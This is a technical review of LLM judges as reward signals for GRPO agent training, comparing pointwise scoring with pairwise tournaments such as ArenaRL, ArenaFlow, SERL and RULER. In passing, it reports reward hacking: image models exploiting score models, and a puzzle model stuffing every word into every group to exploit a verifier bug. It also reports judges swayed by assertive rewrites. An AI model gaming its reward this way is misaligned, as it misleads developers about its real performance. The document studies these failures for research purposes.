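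Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get finer scores from the probabilities behind the judge's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and an ordinary judge reports the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues instead take the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$R = \sum_{g} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the probability of the score token $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose that the judge gives one trajectory a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. An ordinary judge would give both a 4. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1.

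On pairs of successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks, the ordinary judge tied 26.7 per cent of the time and the continuous scores never did. A single continuous evaluation was about as accurate as an average of 16 ordinary ones. But breaking ties also creates errors. For one task, in which an agent had to speed up a database query, Kwok and colleagues repeated the evaluation 100 times:

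| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ties had hidden information, since the weighted averages favoured the successful attempt far more often than the failed one. In GRPO, though, tied attempts get the same advantage, while a wrong ordering pushes the policy towards the failed attempt. Continuous scores therefore improve training only if the correct orderings outweigh the wrong ones over many groups.

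The largest gain came on 500 pairs of videos of robots at work, where the judge had to identify which robot had made more progress. The continuous scores were right for 87.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 70.8 per cent for an ordinary judge based on the same model. The 87.4 per cent figure came from evaluating each pair eight times, so some of the gain may be due to repetition. In a separate experiment, adding the continuous scores to a correctness reward for maths problems let GRPO reach the same accuracy in about 10 per cent fewer training steps.

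These results support using fine-grained scores, but they don't show that comparison is unnecessary. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* sees both trajectories in the same prompt and scores each one, so it can compare them while scoring, as in RULER.

### Direct tests of the two formats

Zhang and colleagues base their claim that comparisons are more reliable than scores on earlier work in decision theory and preference learning. They also describe the usual pointwise judge as scoring only the final answer, while their pairwise judge reads the reasoning and tool calls too. If the pairwise judge does better, it may be because it sees more of each attempt rather than because comparisons are more reliable.

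Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the two formats directly and favoured scoring. They recorded which of two answers to a chat question the judge preferred, then instructed another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of pairwise comparisons, while its preference changed in about 9 per cent of cases with pointwise scores. Four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave similar results.

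A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely change its preference, so this result alone doesn't show that the scores were better. A second experiment used prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed all three rules, pointwise scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. Pairwise judges declared ties in only 2 to 7 per cent, although their prompt allowed them.

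The researchers then paired an answer that followed the rules with one that broke some of them. Both pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring could generally identify the better answer. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer had broken only one or two rules. Pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that comparing is more reliable, because a program determined which answer was better. But rules about paragraphs and keywords suit pointwise scoring, since the judge can check them one by one without seeing another answer. A judge would have more trouble telling whether the second day of a trip is too full without seeing another plan. The answers were also much shorter than agent trajectories.

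Comparison can introduce errors of its own. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one answer in a set of three, the judge reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. Some of those reversals may have been run-to-run noise. If the effect is real, the other attempts in a group call can change which of two trajectories ranks higher, not just their scores.

Pairwise judges also have trouble when the answers are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, much as a policy does in GRPO. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. They also checked how often scoring two answers separately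 gave the same preference as comparing them.

| Judge | Conflicting verdicts, easy | Conflicting verdicts, hard | Scores agree with comparisons, easy | Scores agree with comparisons, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |

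So discrimination collapse, or something very like it, affects comparisons too. People also found the hard version difficult. Their verdicts conflicted in 33.2 per cent of pairs, but that figure includes disagreement between people, because different people judged the two orders.

In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and comparisons agreed slightly less often than two judges picking win, loss or tie at random, who would agree a third of the time. Errors in either format could explain this. Agreement would also be low if the scores often tied and the comparisons rarely did, even if the judge had detected the same clear differences in both formats.

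Feng and colleagues suggest that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, the rate of conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1 per cent. This suggests that developers who compare attempts should set the criteria in advance. It also weakens the argument that a judge doesn't need a consistent standard when comparing attempts.

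In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged the same pairs of answers 50 times by scoring them from 1 to 10 and 50 times by comparing them. The study used only 29 tasks, and both answers to each were good. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. Noise accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variance in scores. In the comparisons, the verdict differed from the majority in 13.6 per cent of trials on average. At most about a third of the questions had no differing verdicts, while 28 per cent of the questions had them in more than 20 per cent of trials.

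These figures offer some support for comparison, which seems to have been considerably more repeatable than scoring on these tasks. If the noise is normally distributed, two single scores with gaps of that size would fall in the right order only about 59 to 66 per cent of the time. A single pairwise verdict matched the majority of the 50 verdicts 86.6 per cent of the time.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, for example by always choosing the more confident answer. Yagubyan interprets the small gaps in score as a sign that a forced choice makes weak or nonexistent differences look decisive. But the comparisons might equally have picked up real differences that the scores missed. The study had no independent measure of which answer was better, so it does not show which explanation is right. The results on assertive rewrites do show that irrelevant features sometimes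 decide a comparison.

### What the four claims support together

GRPO doesn't need absolute scores, so it loses nothing it needs when the judge only compares attempts. When a policy's attempts are close in quality, coarse scores produce ties and noisy scores produce large updates in nearly random directions. These are good reasons to use a judge that can tell similar attempts apart, and to check whether it can. Developers can check by scoring a few groups repeatedly at several stages of training, then comparing how much each attempt's score varies between repeats with how much scores differ between attempts in the same group.

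These results do not establish that comparison is the best way to get such a judge. Comparison is most likely to help when the attempts really differ, the judge's harshness varies between calls, and quality is easier to recognise side by side than to define in advance. Pointwise scores on a fine scale look better when the rubric consists of separate requirements and a confident tone could mislead the judge. A judge that sees the whole group and scores each attempt against fixed criteria has some of the advantages of both, but the other attempts in the prompt can still influence its scores.

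A decisive test would take groups of attempts from late in training, on tasks with a hidden verifier, and have the same judge both compare and score them, reading the same number of tokens each way. It would then count how often each method ranked the better attempt higher. For tasks such as trip planning, careful human rankings would have to replace the verifier, and people also disagree about close cases.

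## Turning pairwise comparisons into rewards

A judge that compares two trajectories returns a verdict on the pair, but GRPO needs a reward for each trajectory. The developer therefore has to choose which pairs to judge and how to convert the verdicts into rewards. The choice of pairs determines most of the cost. The conversion method sets the gaps between rewards, which affect GRPO's updates whether or not the trajectories really differ in quality.

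### Win rates over all pairs

The simplest method compares every attempt with every other one and uses the win rate as the reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \text{ beats } \tau_j]$$

where $N$ is the size of the group. An attempt that beats five of the seven others in a group of eight gets 5/7, or 0.71.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used this reward in an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The policy produces several trajectories, a preference model or some other teacher compares them, and each trajectory's reward is the proportion of its comparisons that it wins. The experiments used continuous control tasks, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot, rather than language models. SPO learned these tasks significantly more efficiently than methods that first train a reward model.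 SPO aims to find a Minimax Winner, a concept from social choice theory (the study of how to combine preferences), which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy can exist even when no single trajectory beats all the others, though it may have to mix several kinds of behaviour.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used win rates with GRPO to train image generators. With pointwise reward models, scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to unnaturally dark pictures and another to oversaturated ones. Wang and colleagues blame scores that were too close together, an explanation *ArenaRL* later gave too. They replaced the scores with win rates from a trained preference model, and report less reward hacking and a 5.84 per cent improvement on their own benchmark. They also argue that win rates help because they vary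 more within a group. Greater variance alone can't be the reason, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. The benefit must come from the order of the images or the relative spacing of their rewards.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies win rates to text and has the policy judge its own answers. The policy writes four answers to each prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, for 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is its share of wins, following the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks candidates by the head-to-head contests they win. The policy is also trained as a judge. A verdict earns 1 if its winner ranks above its loser in the overall ranking, and −1 if it ranks below. This rewards the judge for verdicts that agree with its own overall ranking, even if that ranking is wrong.

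SERL also corrects for length. A win counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than 20 per cent, and SERL multiplies the winner's credit by the ratio of the loser's length to the winner's. A 550-token answer that beats a 500-token answer therefore gets 0.91 of a win. The average summary stayed around 600 tokens with this correction, but grew past 1,000 within a few training steps without it.

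SERL raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent. In this benchmark, a language model compares answers to general questions with reference answers. Without the reward for consistent judging, SERL reached 54.5 per cent. Self-Rewarding, an earlier method in which the model scores its own answers one at a time, reached 51.3 per cent. SERL and Self-Rewarding also use different training algorithms, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of comparing answers.

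Win rates are unusual rewards because their total within a group is fixed. If there are no ties, eight attempts produce 28 wins, so their win rates add up to 28/7 = 4 and average 0.5 however good or bad the attempts are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO trains each attempt to beat the rest of its group in a zero-sum game. A developer who uses win rates presumably wants this competition, but the average reward can't be used to measure progress because it never changes.

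The same analysis shows that GRPO weakens bonuses meant to encourage varied attempts. If developers add a bonus for each attempt's difference from the others, it keeps only 3/7 of its proper weight in groups of eight, and none in groups of two. This happens because an attempt that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

### Comparing with a single reference

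The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight attempts to 120 for sixteen. Judging each attempt against one reference instead takes far fewer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues write in the ArenaRL paper that Writing-Zero, a 2025 method for training on open-ended writing, compares the responses with a random reference and gives winners a positive advantage and losers a negative one.

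Judging each attempt against a reference takes about one comparison per attempt but yields only one bit of information about each. Two attempts that beat the reference get the same advantage even if one is far better. The choice of reference also matters a lot, because every attempt beats a very weak one and loses to a very strong one.

### ArenaRL's tournaments

ArenaRL makes more comparisons than it would if it compared each trajectory with a single reference, but in larger groups it makes far fewer than if it compared every pair. Its judge, Qwen3-Max, reads the user's request, a rubric and two trajectories, each with its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. The judge doesn't see what the tools returned, so it can't, for example, check a train time in the answer against the search result.

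The judge reads two trajectories and scores each one, then reads them in the opposite order and scores them again. The trajectory with the higher total wins. For example, if trajectory A gets 8 and trajectory B gets 7 in the first round, and A gets 6 and B gets 8 in the second, B wins by 15 to 14. Adding the two rounds offsets any advantage from coming first or second in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of arranging the comparisons:

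- **Round robin.** Every attempt meets every other one, and win rates determine the ranking.
- **Anchor-based ranking.** The policy writes one attempt by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares every other attempt with this anchor and ranks the group by the resulting scores.
- **Seeded single elimination.** The anchor comparisons give each attempt a seed. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, with the winners advancing. Attempts that lose in the same round are ranked by their scores so far.
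- **Double elimination.** An attempt drops out after two defeats. The first pairings are random.
- **Swiss system.** Nobody drops out, and each round pairs attempts with the same record. Total wins decide the ranking, followed by the wins of the opponents each attempt has faced.

Seeding a knockout tournament makes the best attempts less likely to meet early. In a random draw of eight, the top two meet in the first round with probability 1/7 and in the semi-final with probability 2/7, so even with a perfect judge, the second-best attempt reaches the final only 57 per cent of the time. If it loses in the first round, it finishes fifth at best, and training discourages it.

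The policy in these tests was Qwen3-8B, which first learned from example trajectories by stronger models. Its score is the percentage of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which two evaluator models preferred its output to a reference trajectory on 250 travel requests. With groups of eight, the formats gave these results:

| Format | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Comparisons for 16 attempts | Travel win rate |
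|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

Judging both orders doubles the number of judge calls. Seeded elimination came within 0.4 points of the round robin with half the comparisons, and with groups of sixteen it would need a quarter. But with 250 requests, a win rate of 32 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, before counting variation between training runs. Every format improved on the starting model, but the results are weak evidence for ranking the formats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeding filters out noise, because seeded elimination beat the round robin on two of the five kinds of request, but sampling error could produce the same pattern.

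### From rank to advantage

Whichever format produces the ranking, ArenaRL converts an attempt's rank, counted from 0 for the best, into a reward:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual. For eight attempts they have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.327:

| Finish in a knockout | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
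| Losing finalist | 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Losing semi-finalists | 2, 3 | 0.71, 0.57 | 0.65, 0.22 |
| First-round losers | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0.00 | −0.22, −0.65, −1.09, −1.53 |

Because the ranking is strict, every group of eight gets these same advantages, even if all eight trip plans are equally good. In that case, one plan still gets 1.53 and another gets −1.53. These differences are pure noise, but they produce as strong an update as the ranking of a group with one excellent plan and seven poor ones.

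If chance decides the order of equally good plans, the errors cancel out over many groups, though they waste compute and cause some random drift in the policy. An irrelevant feature deciding the order is worse. A judge with a slight bias towards long plans would rank the longest first in group after group, and training would steadily push the policy towards longer plans.

The spread of win rates over all pairs gives a hint of whether the trajectories in a group are close in quality. In a group of eight, if coin flips decide all 28 comparisons, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the verdicts follow a consistent order. With four verdicts per pair, as in SERL, the coin-flip figure would fall to about 0.09. Standard GRPO discards this information when it divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, which skips that division, would make smaller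 updates on groups with inconsistent verdicts. It would not do so with tournament ranks, because their spread is the same for every group.

Another remedy is to allow ties. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks programs written for optimisation contests, where a program's score is exact. Tied programs each receive the average of the ranks they occupy. In a group of eight valid programs without ties, the best gets 1 and the others get 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.5, and the algorithm uses these values directly as advantages. If all eight tie, each gets zero. With a language model as the judge, this would help only if the model declared ties when it should, which the pairwise judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues rarely did.

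The extra credit for the winner has a separate purpose, which is to keep several similar attempts from outweighing a better one. Suppose that three of the eight attempts are variants of one decent plan and finish second, third and fourth. With ArenaRL's spacing, their advantages add up to 1.96, which is more than the winner's 1.53, so the update favours the common plan over the better one. With the winner-heavy spacing, they add up to 0.9, against the winner's 1. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each kind of reward, averaged over ten test instances per problem. Raw scores gave a contest rating of 903, evenly spaced ranks 960, and winner-heavy ranks 987. Programs rather than a judge decided the order, so the gain from ranking came from converting scores to ranks, which stops test instances with large numerical scores from dominating the reward, and not from better judgments.

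### ArenaRL against pointwise scoring

For its main results, ArenaRL used seeded elimination with groups of sixteen for travel and eight for research reports. The baseline was GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge and the same rubrics. In the later ArenaFlow paper, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same policy with Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO, again with Qwen3-Max as the judge:

| Method | What the judge read | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Research tasks with a valid answer |
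|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO, pointwise scores | Answer only | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Writing-Zero | Answer only | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO | Answer only | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Reasoning, tool calls and answer | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

Pointwise training did not change the travel score, while ArenaRL more than doubled it. Some of that difference may come from the extra material that ArenaRL's judge read. However, Pref-GRPO, whose judge compared answers without seeing the reasoning or tool calls, still scored 15.8 points higher than pointwise GRPO on travel, so comparison seems to account for much of the gain. The remaining 9.6 points between Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL could come from the extra material, the scoring in both orders or the tournament.

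The pairwise methods also had the benefit of more judging. For eight groups of sixteen attempts, ArenaFlow reports 128 judge calls and 0.29 million tokens for pointwise GRPO, 240 calls and 1.52 million tokens for ArenaRL, and 960 calls and 3.87 million tokens for Pref-GRPO. ArenaRL's 240 calls match one call per comparison, although judging each pair in both orders should take 480.

On the research tasks, most of the pointwise model's attempts ran out of context before they produced an answer. The win rates in the table cover only valid answers, so the pointwise figure of 25.2 per cent comes from 17 reports. Counting missing answers as losses would give about 4 per cent for pointwise GRPO, 5 per cent for the starting model and 64 per cent for ArenaRL. By that measure, pointwise training made the model slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weaknesses of scalar scores,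 including a bias towards length. But an attempt with no answer should be the easiest to mark down. The drop in valid answers from 32 to 17 per cent therefore suggests a fault in the baseline that has little to do with telling good reports apart, and penalising missing answers might have fixed much of it.

Open-ended writing doesn't have this complication. The starting model averaged 72.2 points on three public writing benchmarks. Training it with pointwise scores (GRPO) raised the average to 73.6, and training it with ArenaRL's tournament ranks raised it to 80.3.

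Larger groups also improved ArenaRL's travel score, from 20.8 per cent with two attempts per group to 32.5 with eight and 41.8 with sixteen. Each step used eight groups regardless of their size, so groups of sixteen provided twice as many attempts to learn from as groups of eight. The experiment doesn't show whether sixteen attempts at one request are better than eight attempts at each of two requests.

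The win rates on travel and research average the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-Max was also the judge in training. A policy that had learned to match Qwen3-Max's preferences would therefore score well with one of the two evaluators, whether or not its plans were better. The pointwise baseline was trained with the same judge and could have learned those preferences too, but it may have learned less from the judge overall, including less about its preferences.

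Zhang and colleagues found that the evaluators' verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9 per cent of the time, which they take as evidence that the gains aren't just due to overfitting to the judge. But the other 26.1 per cent of verdicts could still disproportionately favour ArenaRL, which could happen if the policy had learned what the judge overrates. Human win rates for each trained model would have been more informative.

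Results from another evaluator are more reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers to the 100 difficult research tasks in DeepResearch Bench, where pointwise GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. The order is the same as on the research tasks in the table, but the gaps are much smaller. Alibaba's map service, Amap, also tested ArenaRL on its own data, and its core business metric for open-ended planning rose from 69 to 80 per cent.

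### When preferences go round in a circle

A ranking assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Preferences that break this rule are intransitive, and they can arise without any error. Suppose that a judge prefers whichever of two trip plans is better on more of three criteria:

| Plan | Price | Pace for the child | Sights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
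| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Plan A beats plan B on price and pace, B beats plan C on price and sights, and C beats A on pace and sights, so no plan is best overall.

Now add a plan D that loses to all three. In a knockout, the draw decides who wins:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–D, B–C | A–B | A |
| B–D, A–C | B–C | B |
| C–D, A–B | C–A | C |

The winner's advantage is 1.34 and the losing finalist's is 0.45. The third plan in the circle gets at most −0.45, so training discourages it because of the bracket draw. Seeding makes the draw less arbitrary, but the seeds depend on how each plan did against the anchor. Win rates handle this group better. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons and get 0.58, while D gets −1.73. Ou and colleagues say that the Copeland method resolves such cycles and gives a clear final order, but in this example it produces a three-way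 tie, which seems right.

Noise also produces cycles. If a judge has a consistent underlying order but each verdict follows it only with probability $p$, three attempts form a cycle with probability

$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2 p = p(1-p)$$

If a judge picked winners by coin flip, 25 per cent of triples would form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single verdict agreed with the majority of 50 repeats 86.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 12 per cent of triples would form a cycle even if the judge's underlying preferences had none. A group of eight trajectories contains 56 triples, so six or seven would be circular.

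The rate at which verdicts conflict gives another rough estimate of the cycle rate. Two independent verdicts on the same pair conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the cycle rate. When Feng and colleagues had judges compare answers by the same model in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted in 25 per cent of pairs and GPT-4o-mini's in 50 per cent. If those conflicts were random errors, single verdicts from Gemini would form cycles in about 12 per cent of triples, and single verdicts from GPT-4o-mini in about 25 per cent, the same rate as coin flips. These figures are only approximate, because some of the conflicts must come from a preference for one position. Repeating each comparison in both orders would remove most cycles caused by noise, and any that remained would be better evidence that the judge's preferences are circular.

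Circular preferences can also make training go in circles. When a policy mostly writes plans like A, plans like C win, so training pushes it towards C. Once C is common, plans like B win, and after that plans like A. Gao and colleagues call the circular part of a pairwise reward rotational, and prove that an update containing it isn't the gradient of any objective, so there is no quantity that training steadily improves. The Minimax Winner in this example would write each kind of plan a third of the time and win half its comparisons against any opponent.

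SPO was designed with this problem in mind. The SPO paper describes intransitive preferences as frequent when the judgments of many people are combined, since those people may care about different things. A single judge with a fixed rubric should have fewer, though a rubric with several competing criteria can still produce them, as the trip plans show. If the judge instead gives each plan a weighted total, using fixed weights for the criteria, and then compares the totals, the circle disappears.

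### Spreading a rank over the steps

A rank applies to a whole trajectory, whereas ArenaFlow also gives extra credit to the pivotal steps that the judge names in each winner. It keeps ArenaRL's seeded tournament and uses the rounds to weight this credit. Steps named in later rounds count for more, because the trajectory was then beating stronger opponents. If the tournament has $D$ rounds, round $m$ has the weight

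$$\omega_m = \frac{e^{\eta m/D}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} e^{\eta j/D}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how much more the later rounds count. Each step adds up the weights of the rounds in which the judge named it. Dividing by the highest total in the trajectory gives a credit $g_i^k$ between 0 and 1 for step $k$, whose advantage becomes

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

For example, the winner of a tournament of eight has an advantage of 1.53, with $\eta = 1$. The three rounds have weights of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. If the judge named the ferry search in every round, a hotel check only in the first round and a repeated search never, their credits are 1, 0.23 and 0. The ferry search then gets an advantage of 3.06, the hotel check 1.88 and the repeated search 1.53. The repeated search was useless but still gets the winning attempt's full advantage, though training now reinforces the ferry search twice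 as strongly as the repeated search.

Later rounds count for more only within a single trajectory. Dividing by the highest total always gives the top step a credit of 1, so an attempt that won one round and then lost has its named steps doubled too. This fits poorly with the reason for the weights, which is that steps named in early rounds are less reliable.

ArenaFlow also collects reusable skills. The judge writes them down from the comparisons, another model call merges those from the tournament winner's matches, and the system adds the three most suitable skills to the policy's prompt on later tasks. The judge also reports which skills mattered in winning attempts, and the system stops using a skill if its estimated value is still negative after five evaluations.

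Zhang and colleagues trained both methods without the initial stage of learning from examples. ArenaFlow reached a travel win rate of 55.4 per cent, compared with 35.9 for ArenaRL, and a research win rate of 69.1 per cent, compared with 54.7. On DeepResearch Bench it scored 43.2. Removing one component at a time shows where the travel gain came from:

| Version | Travel win rate |
|---|---|
| ArenaFlow | 55.4% |
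| Equal weight for every round | 51.1% |
| No estimates of skill value | 50.7% |
| No credit for steps | 48.6% |
| No stored skills | 41.2% |
| ArenaRL | 35.9% |

The stored skills account for the largest share of the gain. Step credit seems to add about 5 to 7 points, since the version without skills scored 5.3 points more than ArenaRL, and removing step credit from the full system lowered the score by 6.8. This is a useful gain that requires little extra judging, because the judge identifies the steps in calls it already makes. Repeated training runs would help confirm a difference of this size.

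Three human annotators checked the steps that the judge named as pivotal in 200 comparisons. A majority of the annotators agreed with 82.4 per cent of the judge's choices, and the judge found 76.8 per cent of the steps that the majority considered pivotal. The judge therefore seems better at choosing decisive steps than one might expect. However, people and judges could agree on a step that looks decisive but made no difference. A stricter test would rerun the agent from just before the named step, make it take a different action, and check whether the attempt still won.

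The choice of training judge mattered less than ArenaRL's evaluation might suggest. With GPT-5 as the training judge, ArenaFlow reached 56.8 per cent on travel, slightly more than with Qwen3-Max, even though GPT-5 was not one of the evaluators. The policy can't have achieved that score just by learning the preferences of the model that graded it in training, though it could have learned preferences that all these models share.

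## Judge rankings compared with hand-written reward functions

Zhang and colleagues compared ArenaRL with other ways of using a judge, but many developers are instead choosing between having a judge rank the attempts and writing a reward function for the task. A hand-written reward function is code that computes the reward from measurements the developer chose. It may call a language model for part of the work, but the developer decides what that model checks and how much the result counts.

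### The reward function for an email agent

OpenPipe's ART-E shows what writing a reward function involves. The agent can search a user's inbox and open emails to answer questions such as when someone plans to move to Portland. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) explained how his team trained it, starting from Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model. The inboxes came from the energy company Enron, whose emails became public during court proceedings over its fraud.

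The team built the reward in four steps:

1. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro batches of 20 emails and had it write questions that a user might ask, together with the answers.
2. They filtered out questions that looked unrealistic, which left a few thousand.
3. They had a judge compare the agent's answer with the stored one and decide whether it was right. This took some adjustment, because the judge didn't always draw the line where the team wanted it.
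4. They added about eight smaller terms for other behaviour.

So even this reward relied on a judge, but one with a much narrower job than ranking whole attempts.

One of the smaller terms gave a small bonus for using fewer turns. The agent's average number of turns rose above six early in training, then fell below that of every prompted model the team tested. Another term discouraged made-up answers by giving the agent a much lower reward for a wrong answer than for saying it couldn't find the answer.

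The size of that penalty determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the agent would be right with probability $p$, its expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, answering pays off when the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75 per cent. The developer can therefore choose $c$ according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

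The trained model answered 96 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90 per cent for OpenAI's o3, the best of the prompted models. Training cost about $80 in GPU time, and the project took an experienced machine learning engineer a week.

Hand-written code can also contain mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. In another OpenPipe project, an engineer trained a model to play Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The model made little progress until about step 40, when its score jumped. It had learned to put every word in every group. The verifier didn't check that each group contained only four words, so this answer got a perfect score. The team found the bug by reading the model's outputs, which Corbitt recommends doing in any project.

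### What a judge replaces

RULER, which has a judge score a whole group in one call, would remove some of the work on ART-E and move some of it into text:

| Part of the work | ART-E's hand-written reward | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic inboxes and tools | Needed | Needed |
| Realistic questions | Needed | Needed |
| Correct answers | Gemini writes them | Not needed |
| Judging an attempt | Judge compares the answer with the stored one | Judge compares the attempts with each other |
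| Preferences about behaviour | About eight terms in code | System prompt and rubric |
| Looking for exploits | Needed | Needed |

Using a judge saves the most work by removing the need to supply correct answers, but the judge then has less information to go on. Suppose one email puts the move to Portland in June and a later one postpones it to August. If one of four attempts opened the later email, and the trajectories include what the agent read, the judge can detect that the other three answers are out of date. If none of them opened it, all four answer June and nothing in the trajectories shows that they are wrong. The judge may then rank them by how clearly they explain the wrong date.

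Checking against a stored answer of August would have marked all four wrong, so GRPO would have made no update based on correctness. But stored answers can be wrong too. Gemini was given only 20 emails at a time, so it could have written June as the correct answer if the later email was in a different batch.

Preferences are easier to write in a rubric than in code, but harder to control. A developer can add a sentence telling the judge to prefer an honest "I don't know" to a wrong answer. That sentence doesn't set the value of $c$, so the effective value depends on the judge and may vary between calls. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent means changing one number in code, but with a rubric the developer has to reword the sentence, train again and measure the result. Rubrics are better suited to qualities that are hard to code, such as whether the answer makes clear which email it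 came from.

RULER's judge also reads the system prompt, so a developer who edits the prompt to help the agent use its tools may unintentionally change what the judge rewards.

### RULER's launch results

OpenPipe tested RULER on four production tasks. In the launch post on Hacker News, kcorbitt reported that small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four. They also beat models trained with hand-written rewards on three of the tasks, but only "slightly", according to OpenPipe's documentation. Weights & Biases, which offers RULER as a service, claims only that RULER matched or exceeded hand-written rewards on three of the four.

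The wins over prompted models are weak evidence about the choice of reward. ART-E, which was trained with a hand-written reward, also beat the best prompted model, so the advantage may come from training on the task, whatever the reward. A reader of the launch post asked why o3 did so much worse than Qwen on one of the four tasks, a customer-support agent. The gap could come from a prompt or set of tools that didn't suit o3.

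The comparison with hand-written rewards is more relevant, but it covers only four tasks. If the two kinds of reward were equally good, RULER would win at least three of the four 31 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how much effort went into the hand-written rewards. We can reasonably conclude that a judge's scores can train a model about as well as a hand-written reward on some tasks. That would be useful even without a performance gain, because the judge takes less work to set up.

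OpenPipe claims this saving makes development two to three times faster. A judge doesn't speed up the rest of the project, such as building a realistic environment, which Corbitt considers the other hard part of training an agent. So if the claim refers to the whole project, the reward function must have taken at least half of the work for a twofold gain, and at least two-thirds for a threefold gain. That may be true of a project like ART-E, where someone had to generate and filter thousands of questions and answers, though RULER would still need the questions. It is less plausible for a task whose reward function takes an afternoon to write.

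The developer produced both the performance results and the estimate of development time, and Weights & Biases also has a commercial interest in them, so independent replication would be valuable. It could start from AgentScope's *Email Search Workflow*, which provides an email agent inspired by ART-E for another training framework, but rebuilding the agent wouldn't test RULER. That would require training the same model several times with each kind of reward and comparing the results using stored answers that neither the policy nor RULER's judge had seen.

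### Rubrics written for each task

Developers can also write a separate rubric for each task and have a judge apply it. This takes more work than using RULER's general rubric but gives the judge more specific criteria. For a medical question, the rubric might require the answer to mention a particular drug interaction.

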